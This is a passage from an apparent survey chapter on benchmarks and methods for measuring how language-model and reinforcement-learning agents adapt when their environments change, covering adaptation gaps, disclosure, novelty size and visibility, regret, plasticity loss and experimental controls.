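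Performance may also decline simply because the context has become long. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in AdaExploreBench fell to 1.3% by the last batch, and Wang and colleagues suggest context length as a possible cause. ReScopeBench reduces the problem by starting a new conversation for each task, although the agent's notes still accumulate.

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, separate the effect of a conversation history's length from the effect of its accuracy. They gave six models short tasks with calendar and to-do tools that existed in two versions. For example, the field for a meeting's participants was called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. Agents completed one, three or ten tasks before a final task in the same conversation. When the earlier tasks used a different version of the tool from the final task, success on the final task was 46% after one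 earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. When they used the same version, success stayed between 97% and 100%. The failures were therefore caused by the outdated content rather than the length of the history, at least for histories of up to ten short tasks.

In another test, Xu and colleagues included agents with no earlier tasks. The documentation left out what some values meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. Agents succeeded in 100% of final tasks with valid experience, 63% with no experience and 23% with outdated experience. The agents with no experience show how much of the gap between 100% and 23% came from losing useful knowledge and how much came from following knowledge that had become wrong.

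If an agent stores everything it learns as text, experimenters can copy the whole conversation and all the notes at the injection point, then continue one copy with the change and another without it. Both copies would have the same history, so any lasting difference between them, averaged over enough runs, would come from the change. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) already uses branched sessions to study whether agents keep using a group of tools that has become unreliable. A third copy, with its notes restored to their original state before every task, would provide the frozen score that AdaExploreBench and ReScopeBench lack.

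## Language-model agents tested on matched original and changed tasks

Copying an agent partway through a long sequence, then running one copy with a change and one without, takes many runs. A cheaper comparison gives a fresh agent the same instruction in two environments, one original and one altered, and marks both results with the same grader. The difference between the two success rates is the adaptation gap:

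adaptation gap = success rate on original tasks − success rate on changed tasks

The gap in success rate between original and changed tasks differs from the performance drop in earlier chapters because the agent has no experience of the original environment. The change contradicts an assumption from the model's training, for example that it can write to an ordinary folder. The agent can also adapt during the run, so the gap measures the loss in success rate that remains after any adaptation within that run. It gives no recovery curve, whereas benchmarks that introduce a change into a sequence of tasks can track an agent's score from one task to the next.

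### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) introduce AGNI, a program that builds such pairs for terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer. An arbitrary change might not affect the agent's approach at all, or might make the task impossible. AGNI therefore starts from runs that succeeded:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times, and AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
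2. A model studies the attempts and lists assumptions that the instruction does not guarantee, such as where a file is or how a command behaves.
3. A model proposes changes that would each break one assumption, edits the environment accordingly and writes a new solution.
4. AGNI runs the old and new solutions in the changed environment. The old one must fail and the new one must pass.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must pass, every pass must show a genuine response to the change, and no attempt may try to cheat the grader.

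In one task, the agent must create an archive of two log files with no folder prefix on their names. In the changed environment, an inherited setting makes the usual archiving command add "raw/" to each name. In two runs, GPT-5.4-mini produced the wrong names and saw them. In one, it suspected the setting, switched it off, rebuilt the archive and passed. In the other, it repeated the same command and stopped without fixing the error.

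Replaying the old solution can never pass the changed task, so the check on that solution works like a frozen score of zero. But another agent might solve the task in a way that never relied on the broken assumption, so Singh and colleagues measured how often agents used the changed component. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, 90.7% to 99.0% of runs included a command involving the affected tool or file, and at most 2.7% of successful runs did not. Agents therefore usually encountered the change, but they may not have noticed it.

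### Larger gaps and changed rankings

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on pairs from three collections of terminal tasks, with five runs per task.

| Collection | Pairs | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap in points | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 | 37% |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% | 26.0 | 41% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 16.5 | 29% |

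Endless Terminals has the largest gap in points, but the models lost a larger share of their successes on TB-Lite.

On Endless Terminals, a model's success on the original tasks is a poor guide to its success on the changed ones.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
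| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |

GPT-5.4-mini was slightly ahead of Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but more than 12 points behind both on the changed ones. GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also swapped places.

The way Singh and colleagues chose the tasks may have exaggerated GPT-5.4-mini's fall. They used this model and a weaker one to sort candidate pairs by how much the change hurt performance, then sampled from each group. If the sample included unusually many changes that GPT-5.4-mini had handled badly, its gap would grow more than the other models' gaps. The other reversal doesn't have this problem, but a six-point lead on 140 tasks is less certain.

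GPT-5.5 had an even larger role, because AGNI targeted GPT-5.5's assumptions and discarded every change that the model failed to overcome in eight attempts. The targeting may have widened GPT-5.5's gap, but the filtering must have excluded some of its worst failures, so the net effect is unclear. The average gaps describe this selection of changes rather than software updates in general.

The models also ran with different amounts of reasoning before each action. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini used high effort, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Grok-4.20 ran without reasoning. This matters because GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort, and its gap shrank from 44.0 points to 32.6. But Kimi-2.6 did best on the changed tasks at medium effort, with 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at high effort.

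### Telling the agent what has changed

To find out how much of the gap comes from not knowing about the change, Singh and colleagues added a third condition, in which the instruction states exactly what has changed but not how to respond. They define

recovery fraction = (success with disclosure − success without it) / adaptation gap

Suppose an agent passes 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the changed ones, and 81% of the changed ones when the change is disclosed. Disclosure restores 21 of the 30 points lost, so the recovery fraction is 0.7. Despite its name, this fraction doesn't measure recovery through experience.

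On Endless Terminals, disclosure recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Disclosure gives the agent more help than SAIL-ON's given detection, which reveals only that a change has occurred. An agent that knows the exact change can also plan around it from the start instead of spending some of its 32 turns on a method that will fail. The remaining gap may reflect poor responses to a known change or extra work that the change created.

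### From noticing a change to revising the plan

Singh and colleagues checked whether agents usually miss the change, as a large benefit from disclosure might suggest. A judge based on GPT-5.5 read each run and labelled the stages the agent reached. An agent recognises a change when it treats the evidence as unexpected, diagnoses it when it identifies the cause well enough to guide a response, and revises its strategy when a new method gets past the obstacle.

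| Share of runs on changed tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy successfully | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Repeated a failed approach at least once | 9.8% | 40.7% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, but Grok-4.20 was much less likely to work out the cause. A test that measured only detection would have scored them about the same. This difference in diagnosis explains how disclosure can help agents that have already noticed something is wrong, since it tells them the cause. GPT-5.5 reasoned at high effort and Grok-4.20 did not reason, so the difference may come from the reasoning setting as much as from the models.

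A new approach counts as a revision only if it succeeds, so Grok-4.20 may have changed its plan in more than 47.1% of runs. This definition also makes a link between revision and passing the task almost inevitable. The earlier stages depend less on the result, but the judge, GPT-5.5, had access to whether each run had passed. Singh and colleagues instructed it not to infer a stage from the result alone, but this information could still have influenced its labels. GPT-5.5 also judged both its own runs and those of other models.

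These recoveries were short. On average, the models that adapted best took only 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on the changed tasks than on the original ones, and the weakest took less than one extra turn, partly because they gave up early. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish how agents would cope with several changes or very long tasks.

### A wider gap can accompany better performance

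Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on terminal tasks and tested it on the Endless Terminals pairs. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, compares several attempts at the same task and favours the better ones. ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. The last column shows success on changed tasks as a share of success on original ones.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap in points | Share kept |
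|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO on original tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO on original tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO on original tasks and changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO on original and changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |

Training with ECHO made the model more than three times as likely to pass a changed task, but its success rate on the original tasks rose by more, so the gap between the two widened by 13 points. The untrained model would look better by the gap alone, even though it fails 93% of the changed tasks.

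GRPO on original tasks and ECHO look similar in the gap column but differ in the share of performance the model kept when the environment changed. That share stayed at 20% with GRPO and almost doubled with ECHO. GRPO therefore improved the model's terminal work in general without helping it keep more of its ability in the changed environment.

Including changed tasks in the training helped much more than GRPO on original tasks alone. But AGNI produced both the training and test changes, so the model may partly have learned the kinds of change AGNI makes. On TB-Lite, a separate source of tasks, success on changed tasks rose only from 2.7% to between 4.1% and 5.0%.

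A smaller gap can also accompany worse performance. Singh and colleagues trained one version to label each action as, for example, a diagnosis or a revision, and rewarded it for trying new fixes after a failure. Its gap was 28.8 points, compared with 30.4 for the last model in the table, but its success rate on changed tasks was also lower, at 25.1% compared with 29.5%.

### Adapting a design within a limited number of attempts

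Researchers can measure how success grows with experience by giving an agent repeated attempts at one changed task. *PACE-Bench* (Zhan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a working design for a simulated physical task, changes the physics so that the design fails, and allows 20 attempts to repair it. The design is a short program that builds a structure, such as a bridge for a vehicle, and controls any moving parts. In one changed version of the bridge task, the gap is wider, gravity is stronger and wind acts on the structure.

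Each of the 36 tasks has four changed environments, which makes 144 pairs. After every attempt, the simulator reports what failed and by how much, such as when a joint broke and how far the load exceeded its limit. The agent also receives a list of properties that might have changed, so the test measures the response to a suspected change rather than unprompted detection.

Zhan and colleagues count a pair as solved if at least one of two runs succeeds. Qwen3-14B had the best result on the full benchmark, solving 35.9% of pairs with Reflexion, a method in which the model explains each failure in writing before revising its design. Without this step, it solved 32.0%. On the 24 pairs about static structures, GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% with 20 attempts. In a separate test with five attempts, it solved 36.4%. The two GPT-5.5 results give two rough points on a recovery curve.

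In the paper's from-scratch controls, the Qwen3 models designed a solution without seeing the old one. They solved 32.3% of the original environments but only 6.4% to 13.4% of the changed ones, so the changed environments were harder even for an agent with no outdated design to abandon. The old design still helped, since the three Qwen3 models solved about 20% of the changed environments on average with it, roughly twice as many as without it.

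Zhan and colleagues told three Qwen3 models the exact new values on about 48 pairs, using three methods of revision. This disclosure helped the smallest model with every method. Of the six results for the two larger models, four got worse, one was unchanged and one improved. The best result was 14.6% with disclosure and 17.9% without it. With so few pairs, most of these differences could be chance, but nothing suggests a benefit close to the one terminal agents gained from disclosure.

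Zhan and colleagues conclude that agents find it harder to redesign a mechanism than to infer what changed. The contrast with AGNI fits this explanation. Once an agent knows that a setting is adding "raw/" to file names, it can fix the problem with one command, but it can know the new strength of gravity and still not know how to build a bridge. However, the researchers tested disclosure only on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and a stronger model might make better use of the information.

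They also studied revision without a model judge by measuring how similar an agent's successive programs were. They classed a failure as "design fixation" if the last few programs were nearly identical and the score stayed low and flat. Design fixation accounted for 41.0% of failures for the plain method and 47.1% for ACE, which keeps a record of strategies from earlier attempts. This rule is easy to reproduce, but it doesn't distinguish between an agent that misunderstood the problem and one that had no better idea.

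The scores are low partly because the researchers made each change harder until Qwen3-4B, a small model, failed it in two runs. Relying on a single model in this way removed easy changes from the test, whereas AGNI's selection with GPT-5.5 removed changes that were too hard.

### Linked versions of an environment

Software in use changes many times, but a matched pair of tasks contains only one change. *EvoArena* links several versions of an environment into a chain, and each version includes the earlier changes. In one chain, the agent always has to publish a web page, but the deployment method, folder, permissions and code repository rules change in turn. The benchmark has 441 terminal tasks in 89 chains, 493 software tasks in 50 chains and 505 questions about people's changing preferences.

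Agents averaged a 39.6% success rate across the three areas. There is no matching score for unchanged environments, so this figure does not show how much the changes reduced performance. New versions can also alter the instructions and tests, which AGNI keeps fixed, so an agent may fail because the task became harder or succeed because the instructions revealed the change.

The main added measure is chain accuracy, which for terminal tasks is the share of chains in which the agent solves every version. Step accuracy is the share of individual versions it solves. GPT-5.5 scored 62.8% on step accuracy and 31.8% on chain accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer versions (53.8%) but completed more chains (39.3%), so its successes were more concentrated in certain tasks. An operator who needs one job to keep working through every update might reasonably prefer Gemini.

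Chain accuracy can exaggerate small differences. A memory that records what changed and why raised GPT-5.5's step accuracy by 2.3 points, or about ten tasks, and its chain accuracy by 13.7 points, or about twelve chains. Almost every extra success must have completed a chain, which could easily be partly due to luck. For software tasks, chain accuracy is instead the share of the chain that the agent completes before its first failure. An agent that fails only the fourth of ten steps would score 30% under this formula and zero under the formula for terminal tasks.

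In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) control the type of change in each version of an environment. Their system, ProEvolve, represents the environment's data and tools as a graph. Starting with a simulated online shop, it adds a new capability, then adds shortcuts to information that previously took several steps to reach, and finally removes some tools or data. They built 50 such sequences, with 200 environments and 3,000 tasks, and a smaller set for airline booking. The table shows the average share of steps that agents completed in the shop tasks.

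| Model | Original | Capability added | Shortcuts added | Tools or data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Li and colleagues compare every version with the original and report that removal hurt all the models except Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the removal came after two other changes. All five models did worse than on the version just before the removal, by between 0.03 and 0.32.

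Counting tool calls revealed behaviour that was not visible in the scores. After the removal, GPT-5 averaged 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1 in the original environment, while completing fewer steps. Li and colleagues attribute this to repeated attempts to use tools that no longer worked. After the shortcuts appeared, GPT-5 completed more steps but averaged 14.9 calls, so its higher score does not show that it took the shorter routes.

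ProEvolve generates new tasks for every version of the environment, so a model's score could rise because the later tasks happened to suit it. The paper's description of the comparisons between versions as counterfactual, meaning that only the environment differs, is therefore too strong.

*EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by rerunning the same tasks as the agent's collection of tools, saved skills or specialist helper agents grows. Performance on tasks from earlier stages fell by 12.1% with more tools, 13.8% with more skills and 46.4% with more helpers, although everything the tasks required was still available. The old solutions still worked, so the agent had no broken assumption to correct. A drop on matched tasks can therefore come from having more options to choose between, and AGNI's check that the old solution fails helps to distinguish this from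 a failure to adapt.

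## How the size, visibility and relevance of a change affect the scores

Two agents with the same ability to adapt can get very different scores if they face different changes. One change may alter more of the environment than another, be harder to notice, or be less relevant to the task. To compare agents fairly, an experimenter has to describe the change separately from the agents' response to it.

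In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) define a novelty as the difference between two environments and provide a formal language for describing it. They argue that the definition should not depend on the agent, because if a novelty is whatever differs from an agent's past experience, two agents face the same novelty only if they have had identical experiences. Their definition lets different agents take the same test and other researchers repeat it, but it doesn't measure how large a change is. Balloch acknowledges that NovGrid's barrier, shortcut and delta types also lack a measure of how much two environments differ.

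### Measuring the size of a change

Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, estimate how difficult a change is from the solutions that work before and after it. They took 100 levels of an Angry Birds clone, made a changed copy of each, and let 50 random agents explore both versions for 100 episodes. Every sequence of shots that passed a level counted as a solution. For solutions with the same number of shots, their measure is roughly

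distance = (old solutions − new solutions + total shift) / the larger number of solutions

The total shift is the sum of the differences between solutions in one set and their nearest matches in the other, with each difference on a scale from 0 to 1. As printed, the formulas divide by the larger number twice, which would give tiny values for large sets and is hard to reconcile with the published results. Nikonova and colleagues grade a change as easy if the distance is 0 or less, medium if it is above 0 and up to 0.3, and hard if it is above 0.3. Three invented changes show how the measure behaves.

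| Solutions before | Solutions after | Average shift | Distance | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.64 | Hard |
| 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Medium |
| 80 | 100 | 0.25 | 0 | Easy |

In the last row, none of the old solutions work any more, but the extra solutions cancel out the shift. An agent that repeated its old shots would fail every time after this "easy" change. The distance is therefore a better measure of how hard the changed levels are for an agent that searches from scratch than of how badly an old policy will do.

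Nikonova and colleagues compared their predictions for 12 changes with the results of agents built to handle novelty, using more than 1,000 levels per change.

| Predicted difficulty | Number of changes | Average change in pass rate | Pass rate after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | −1.3% | 39.5% |
| Medium | 5 | −10.8% | 38.7% |
| Hard | 3 | −19.3% | 22.1% |

The averages were in the predicted order, although pass rates after easy and medium changes were almost the same. Predictions for individual changes were less reliable. Two changes had nearly identical distances (−0.15 and −0.16), but the pass rate rose by 20% after one and fell by 5% after the other. Across all 12 changes, the correlation between the distance and the fall in pass rate is 0.70, but it drops to 0.26 without the two most extreme changes. The method also needs a task that random agents sometimes solve, so it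 would find no solutions in NovGrid's key task, where a random agent never earned any reward.

In *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, Alspector (2021) proposes measuring a change by how much an agent would have to edit its model of the world to make it good enough for the changed task. The representation edit distance is this amount of editing divided by the length of the new model. Both the old and new models should be as compressed as possible, so that repetition doesn't inflate the amount of editing. Alspector suggests using the difference between the two models' lengths as the amount of editing, but this would miss NovGrid's key swap, since replacing "yellow" with "blue" in a rule hardly changes the rule's length.

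Another measure that Alspector describes, the normalized compression distance, avoids this problem:

distance = (*Z*(both) − *Z*(shorter)) / *Z*(longer)

*Z* is the compressed length of a description. Suppose the rules before and after the key swap each compress to 1,000 bits, and a file containing both compresses to 1,020, because the second set mostly repeats the first. The distance is (1,020 − 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.02. The change is tiny by this measure, yet the PPO agent in NovGrid lost nearly all its reward because every successful route depended on the one rule that changed. Changing fifty rules about rooms that the agent never enters could leave its score the same.

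The amount of editing also depends on how the agent stores its knowledge. WorldCloner, the rule-based agent in Balloch's dissertation, could correct the single rule about the key, while a neural network may have to adjust thousands of weights. Alspector accepts this, describing novelty as "in the eye of the beholder". A distance based on the agent's own model might predict how difficult a change will be for that agent, but it can't be a neutral scale for comparing agents. Alspector gives only hypothetical examples and leaves experimental tests to future research.

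*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes measures of dimensionality, sparsity and diversity to estimate the complexity of whole environments. It separates intrinsic complexity, which exists whatever the agent does, from extrinsic complexity, which depends on the agent and its skills. It also distinguishes complexity, which describes the space of possibilities, from difficulty, the challenge posed by a specific novelty. Two changes to the same game can therefore differ in difficulty even though the original game's complexity is the same.

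Complexity measures are more useful for comparing testbeds. Doctor and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle whose software worked in a simple simulator. In the open sea, such software may constantly report mismatches between its sensors and its model, and get stuck replanning. An agent's false-alarm rate in a simple testbed may therefore be a poor predictor of its rate in a more complex one.

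Given these problems, the safest way to study size is to vary one change and keep everything else the same. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) did this in CartPole in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. Their agent chose whether to push the cart left or right by simulating the effect of each push, and they never let it correct the simulation after a change. To measure how much two worlds differed, they started both from the same observed state, applied the same push and squared the difference between the resulting observations. The average over many states measures how badly the agent's predictions fit the new world.

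When Boult and colleagues changed the strength of the agent's push on the cart, dissimilarity grew with the size of the change, but the agent's reward stayed the same over a wide range. Reasonable changes to gravity or the length of the pole did not lower the reward either. The agent only had to choose which direction to push, and these changes probably left the right direction the same in most states. A sideways force on the cart did affect the choice, and the reward fell as the force increased. Once the force exceeded the agent's own push, no agent could have kept the pole up. The size of a change is therefore informative only within one kind of change, and only while the task remains possible.

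### Changes that an agent cannot see or never meets

In theory, a larger change in what the agent observes allows faster detection, but only if the agent observes the change. An agent can see a new colour immediately, but it has to move a heavier block to discover the difference if the block looks the same as before. An agent's usual behaviour may also fail to reveal a change. In one of the changes that Balloch and colleagues built into NovGrid, picking up an object takes one command instead of two in a row. An agent that always gives both commands may never find out that the second is unnecessary.

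Pinto, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains*, devised a measure of visibility that does not depend on the tested agent. It applies to Angry Birds levels in which some objects look normal but have an altered physical property. The calculation assumes a perfect observer, who will notice the change as soon as an object moves in an unexpected way. It has three steps:

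1. Find the objects that a bird can hit directly.
2. Work out which other objects would move after each possible hit.
3. Check whether the movement would reveal the altered property. For example, altered friction shows when a block slides but not when it simply falls.

Pinto and colleagues then average two scores, each ranging from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). The first is based on the share of possible targets that would reveal nothing, and the second on the number of uninformative shots that even a well-chosen sequence would need. Suppose a player has four birds. No target reveals the change on the first shot, but two of the eight targets do on the second, including the best one. The target score is (1 + 6/8) / 4 = 0.44, the shot score is 1/4 = 0.25, and their average is 0.34. If no shot could reveal the change, both scores would be 1.

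To check the measure, Pinto and colleagues asked 20 people to look for changes in 15 levels, after practising on normal ones. The three changes were pigs that fell more slowly, wood that bounced more and stone that was harder to destroy. People detected each change most often in the levels graded easy and least often in those graded hard. Detection of the slow pigs fell from 100% in the easy levels to 0% in the hard ones. Each change was the same size in every level, so the arrangement of the objects must have caused the difference. An agent's detection rate for the same change could likewise vary between 0% and 100%, depending on the levels in which evaluators introduce it.

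The number of shots people needed matched the predictions less well. For the stone blocks, they needed more shots in the easy levels than in the medium ones, perhaps because some players used extra shots to confirm what they had seen. The measure also doesn't account for the size of a change, so a doubled mass and a tripled mass count the same, although the larger change should be easier to see.

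Exploration affects how soon an agent encounters a hidden change and whether it can recover. Suppose a locked door becomes unlocked, and an agent that normally fetches the key first goes straight to the door in 1% of episodes. It will take 100 episodes on average to discover the change, with a 99% chance of discovering it within 500. If it goes straight to the door in only 0.1% of episodes, the average is 1,000 episodes and the chance within 500 is 39%. In the other 61% of 500-episode trials, the agent has no evidence from which to detect the change or learn the shorter route. Even when the agent does discover the change, one such episode may not be enough to change its policy, so low exploration can also slow the learning that follows.

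In Balloch's tests, the kinds of exploration that helped most with adaptation also made the original task slower to learn. An experimenter who reports only recovery time will miss this slowdown, because it happens before the change.

The experimenter can record when the agent first encounters evidence of the change, and can also force an encounter, for example by starting some episodes at the unlocked door with no key. If the agent then learns the shorter route, it failed earlier because it had not encountered the change. Telling the agent about the change tests something similar, but also gives it an explanation it would otherwise have to work out.

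Every solution to a changed level in *NovPhy* involves the change and differs from the normal solution, so an agent cannot solve the level without encountering the change. *NovPhy* acknowledges that requiring a different solution makes detection trivial, because an agent only has to notice that its usual solution has stopped working. The paper suggests testing detection in separate trials where the same solution works before and after the change, but it does not include any.

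### Changes that do not matter to the task

A change can be large and obvious without affecting the task. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) notes that some tasks never involve certain parts of an environment. An experimenter who includes changes to those parts will measure a smaller average performance drop, even if the agent is no better at adapting.

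Boult and colleagues separate differences in the world from differences that matter by using regret. They take an agent that acted optimally in the original world, freeze it and test it in the changed one:

regret = loss from the old best action − loss from the best action available now

If the regret is above zero, the agent could do better by changing its behaviour. In general, zero regret means only that the agent has nothing to gain by adapting. A change with zero regret can still affect performance, although Boult and colleagues say it does not. In an invented example, an agent's loss is the time it needs to reach the goal, and its usual route takes 20 seconds.

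| Change | Old route now | Best route now | Time lost since the change | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wall changes colour | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| A shorter route opens | 20 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Mud slows movement on the old route | 40 | 26 | 20 | 14 |
| Mud slows movement everywhere | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

The two mud changes cause the same performance drop, but the agent can recover from only one of them. The new route causes no drop but has a regret of 8. Regret therefore shows both when the agent missed a shortcut and when a loss was unavoidable.

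Calculating regret requires an optimal agent, which Nikonova and colleagues note may be hard to obtain. Boult and colleagues allow any reference agent as a substitute when they compare worlds, but the result depends on which agent is used. If two routes to a goal are equally good, blocking one may ruin one optimal policy but not another. The experimenter can test several reference agents and report how often the change affected them.

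Boult and colleagues also distinguish regret in the world from regret based on what the agent could observe. Suppose an invisible pendulum sometimes hits the pole in CartPole. An all-knowing agent could prepare for each blow, but even the best agent limited to ordinary observations could not. They call a case like this, where the two kinds of regret differ, a "nuisance" novelty. Balloch uses the same word for changes that leave the best solution the same. Boult and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid these cases or account for them in the scoring, since an agent could otherwise lose points for failing to use information it never had.

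Irrelevant changes distort an average. Suppose an experimenter tests the agent from the worked example on ten changes, four of which are irrelevant. After each of the other six, the agent's score falls by 0.75 and takes 300 episodes to settle again.

| | Average over all ten changes | Average over the six relevant changes |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Recovery time, in episodes | 180 | 300 |

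The average drop over all ten changes is (6 × 0.75 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 0.45. If only one of the ten changes were irrelevant, the same agent would have an average drop of 0.675 and look 50% more fragile. The mix of changes would also affect detection rates, because an agent that looks for changes in its own score could detect at most six of the ten changes in the first test and nine in the second.

The experimenter has to decide which changes are relevant by using a reference agent or analysing the task, preferably before the test. AGNI, for example, replays an old solution to check that the change breaks it. Leaving out every change that caused no drop in performance would penalise robust agents, because it would also remove relevant changes that they handled perfectly.

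Irrelevant changes are still worth testing if the experimenter reports them separately. An agent that sees a wall change colour and discards a working policy has adapted when it should not have. A test with only relevant changes would never reveal this fault and might reward it.

### When the task becomes harder or easier

Even a relevant change may lower an agent's score mainly because the new task is harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tries to rule this out by making tasks easier. Its HackAtari collection changes Atari games by altering values in the game's memory. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one altered version all the cars stand still. If an agent does worse in that version than in normal traffic, greater difficulty cannot be the reason.

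Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of agent on about 30 variations of 17 games, without further training. Every kind scored significantly lower over the whole set than on the original games. SCoBots, agents that represent a game as separate objects, lost the least, at 20%. Earlier research had found a likely cause of such failures in Pong, where agents had learned to judge the ball's position from the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball. If the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, the game is no harder for a person, but the agent loses that cue.

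Blüml and colleagues also recruited 128 people, who practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played a variation for 15. They report that people coped far better than the agents. But unlike the agents, people could learn while they played the variation. The experiment is good evidence that the agents' policies were brittle, but it doesn't show how quickly the agents would have recovered with more training.

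Simplified tasks help explain a drop in performance, but experimenters also need to study changes that make a task harder. In those cases, a control agent trained from scratch on the changed task gives an estimate of what an agent can still achieve.

### Networks that learn more slowly after long training

Slow recovery may also have little to do with the change. Neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn from new data, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In most of the controlled experiments, the agent trains until its score settles, often for millions of steps, before a rule changes. By then the network may be slower to learn than a new one.

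This complicates comparisons with a from-scratch control, because the control has both a fresh network and no outdated habits. In Balloch's lava test, most agents adapted to deadly lava more slowly than new agents learned the maze. Lost plasticity may be another reason for this, besides too little exploration, but the published recovery times are not enough to separate these explanations.

How much an agent explores may affect its plasticity. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied PPO agents that choose actions from a bell-shaped distribution, as is common in robot control. They found that the width of this distribution, which determines how much the agent varies its actions, significantly affected the extent of plasticity loss. If an agent with more random actions recovers faster, it may have found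 the change sooner, kept more of its ability to learn, or both.

In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on three simulated control tasks with different amounts of noise in their observations and actions. Noise could speed up plasticity loss in harder tasks but helped preserve plasticity in easier ones. Methods for preserving plasticity made learning more robust in the two harder tasks. In the most difficult noisy conditions, however, agents failed mainly because their estimates of future reward were unstable, so a slow recovery may not come from lost plasticity.

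Bordne and Biedenkapp also found that plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training. A control agent trained from scratch could therefore lose plasticity during its own test, and shortening the tested agent's training from ten million steps to five million might not preserve much more of its plasticity.

*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) notes that most research on plasticity has used abrupt task changes, and reports that networks can keep their plasticity when the environment changes gradually and that blending one task into the next reduces the loss. Since a novelty is abrupt by definition, experimenters can't blend the old and new environments without changing what they are testing. They can inject the same change into copies of an agent saved at several points after its score has settled. If the later copies recover more slowly from the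 same starting score, the extra training is responsible, but it may have made the policy more rigid rather than reduced plasticity. Giving the later copies the same amount of exploration as the earlier ones would help distinguish these causes.

Language-model agents whose weights stay fixed during a test cannot lose plasticity in this way, although outdated notes can also slow their recovery.

### Matching each confound to a control

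The following controls deal with different confounds, so an experimenter will usually need more than one.

| Possible confound | Control | What the control leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| The old policy still works, so a good score requires no adaptation | Frozen agent | Whether the agent missed a better solution, and why the old policy survived |
| The task has become harder or easier | From-scratch control | Whether a better learner or longer training would achieve more |
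| Irrelevant changes reduce the average drop | Irrelevant-change trials, reported separately | Whether a change that is irrelevant to the reference agent matters to another agent |
| Scores drift or the agent gives alarms without any change | No-change trials | Why the agent responds as it does when a real change occurs |
| The agent cannot see the change or never meets it | Disclosure | Whether the agent would have found the change, and whether it could have worked out the cause |
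| Changes differ in size or in their effect on the best solution | Reporting by type of change, with several sizes of each | How to compare the sizes of different types, and how the agent would handle types outside the test |
| Long training has made the network slower to learn | From-scratch control, plus copies of the agent saved at different points in training | Whether the cause is lost plasticity, outdated habits or too little exploration |
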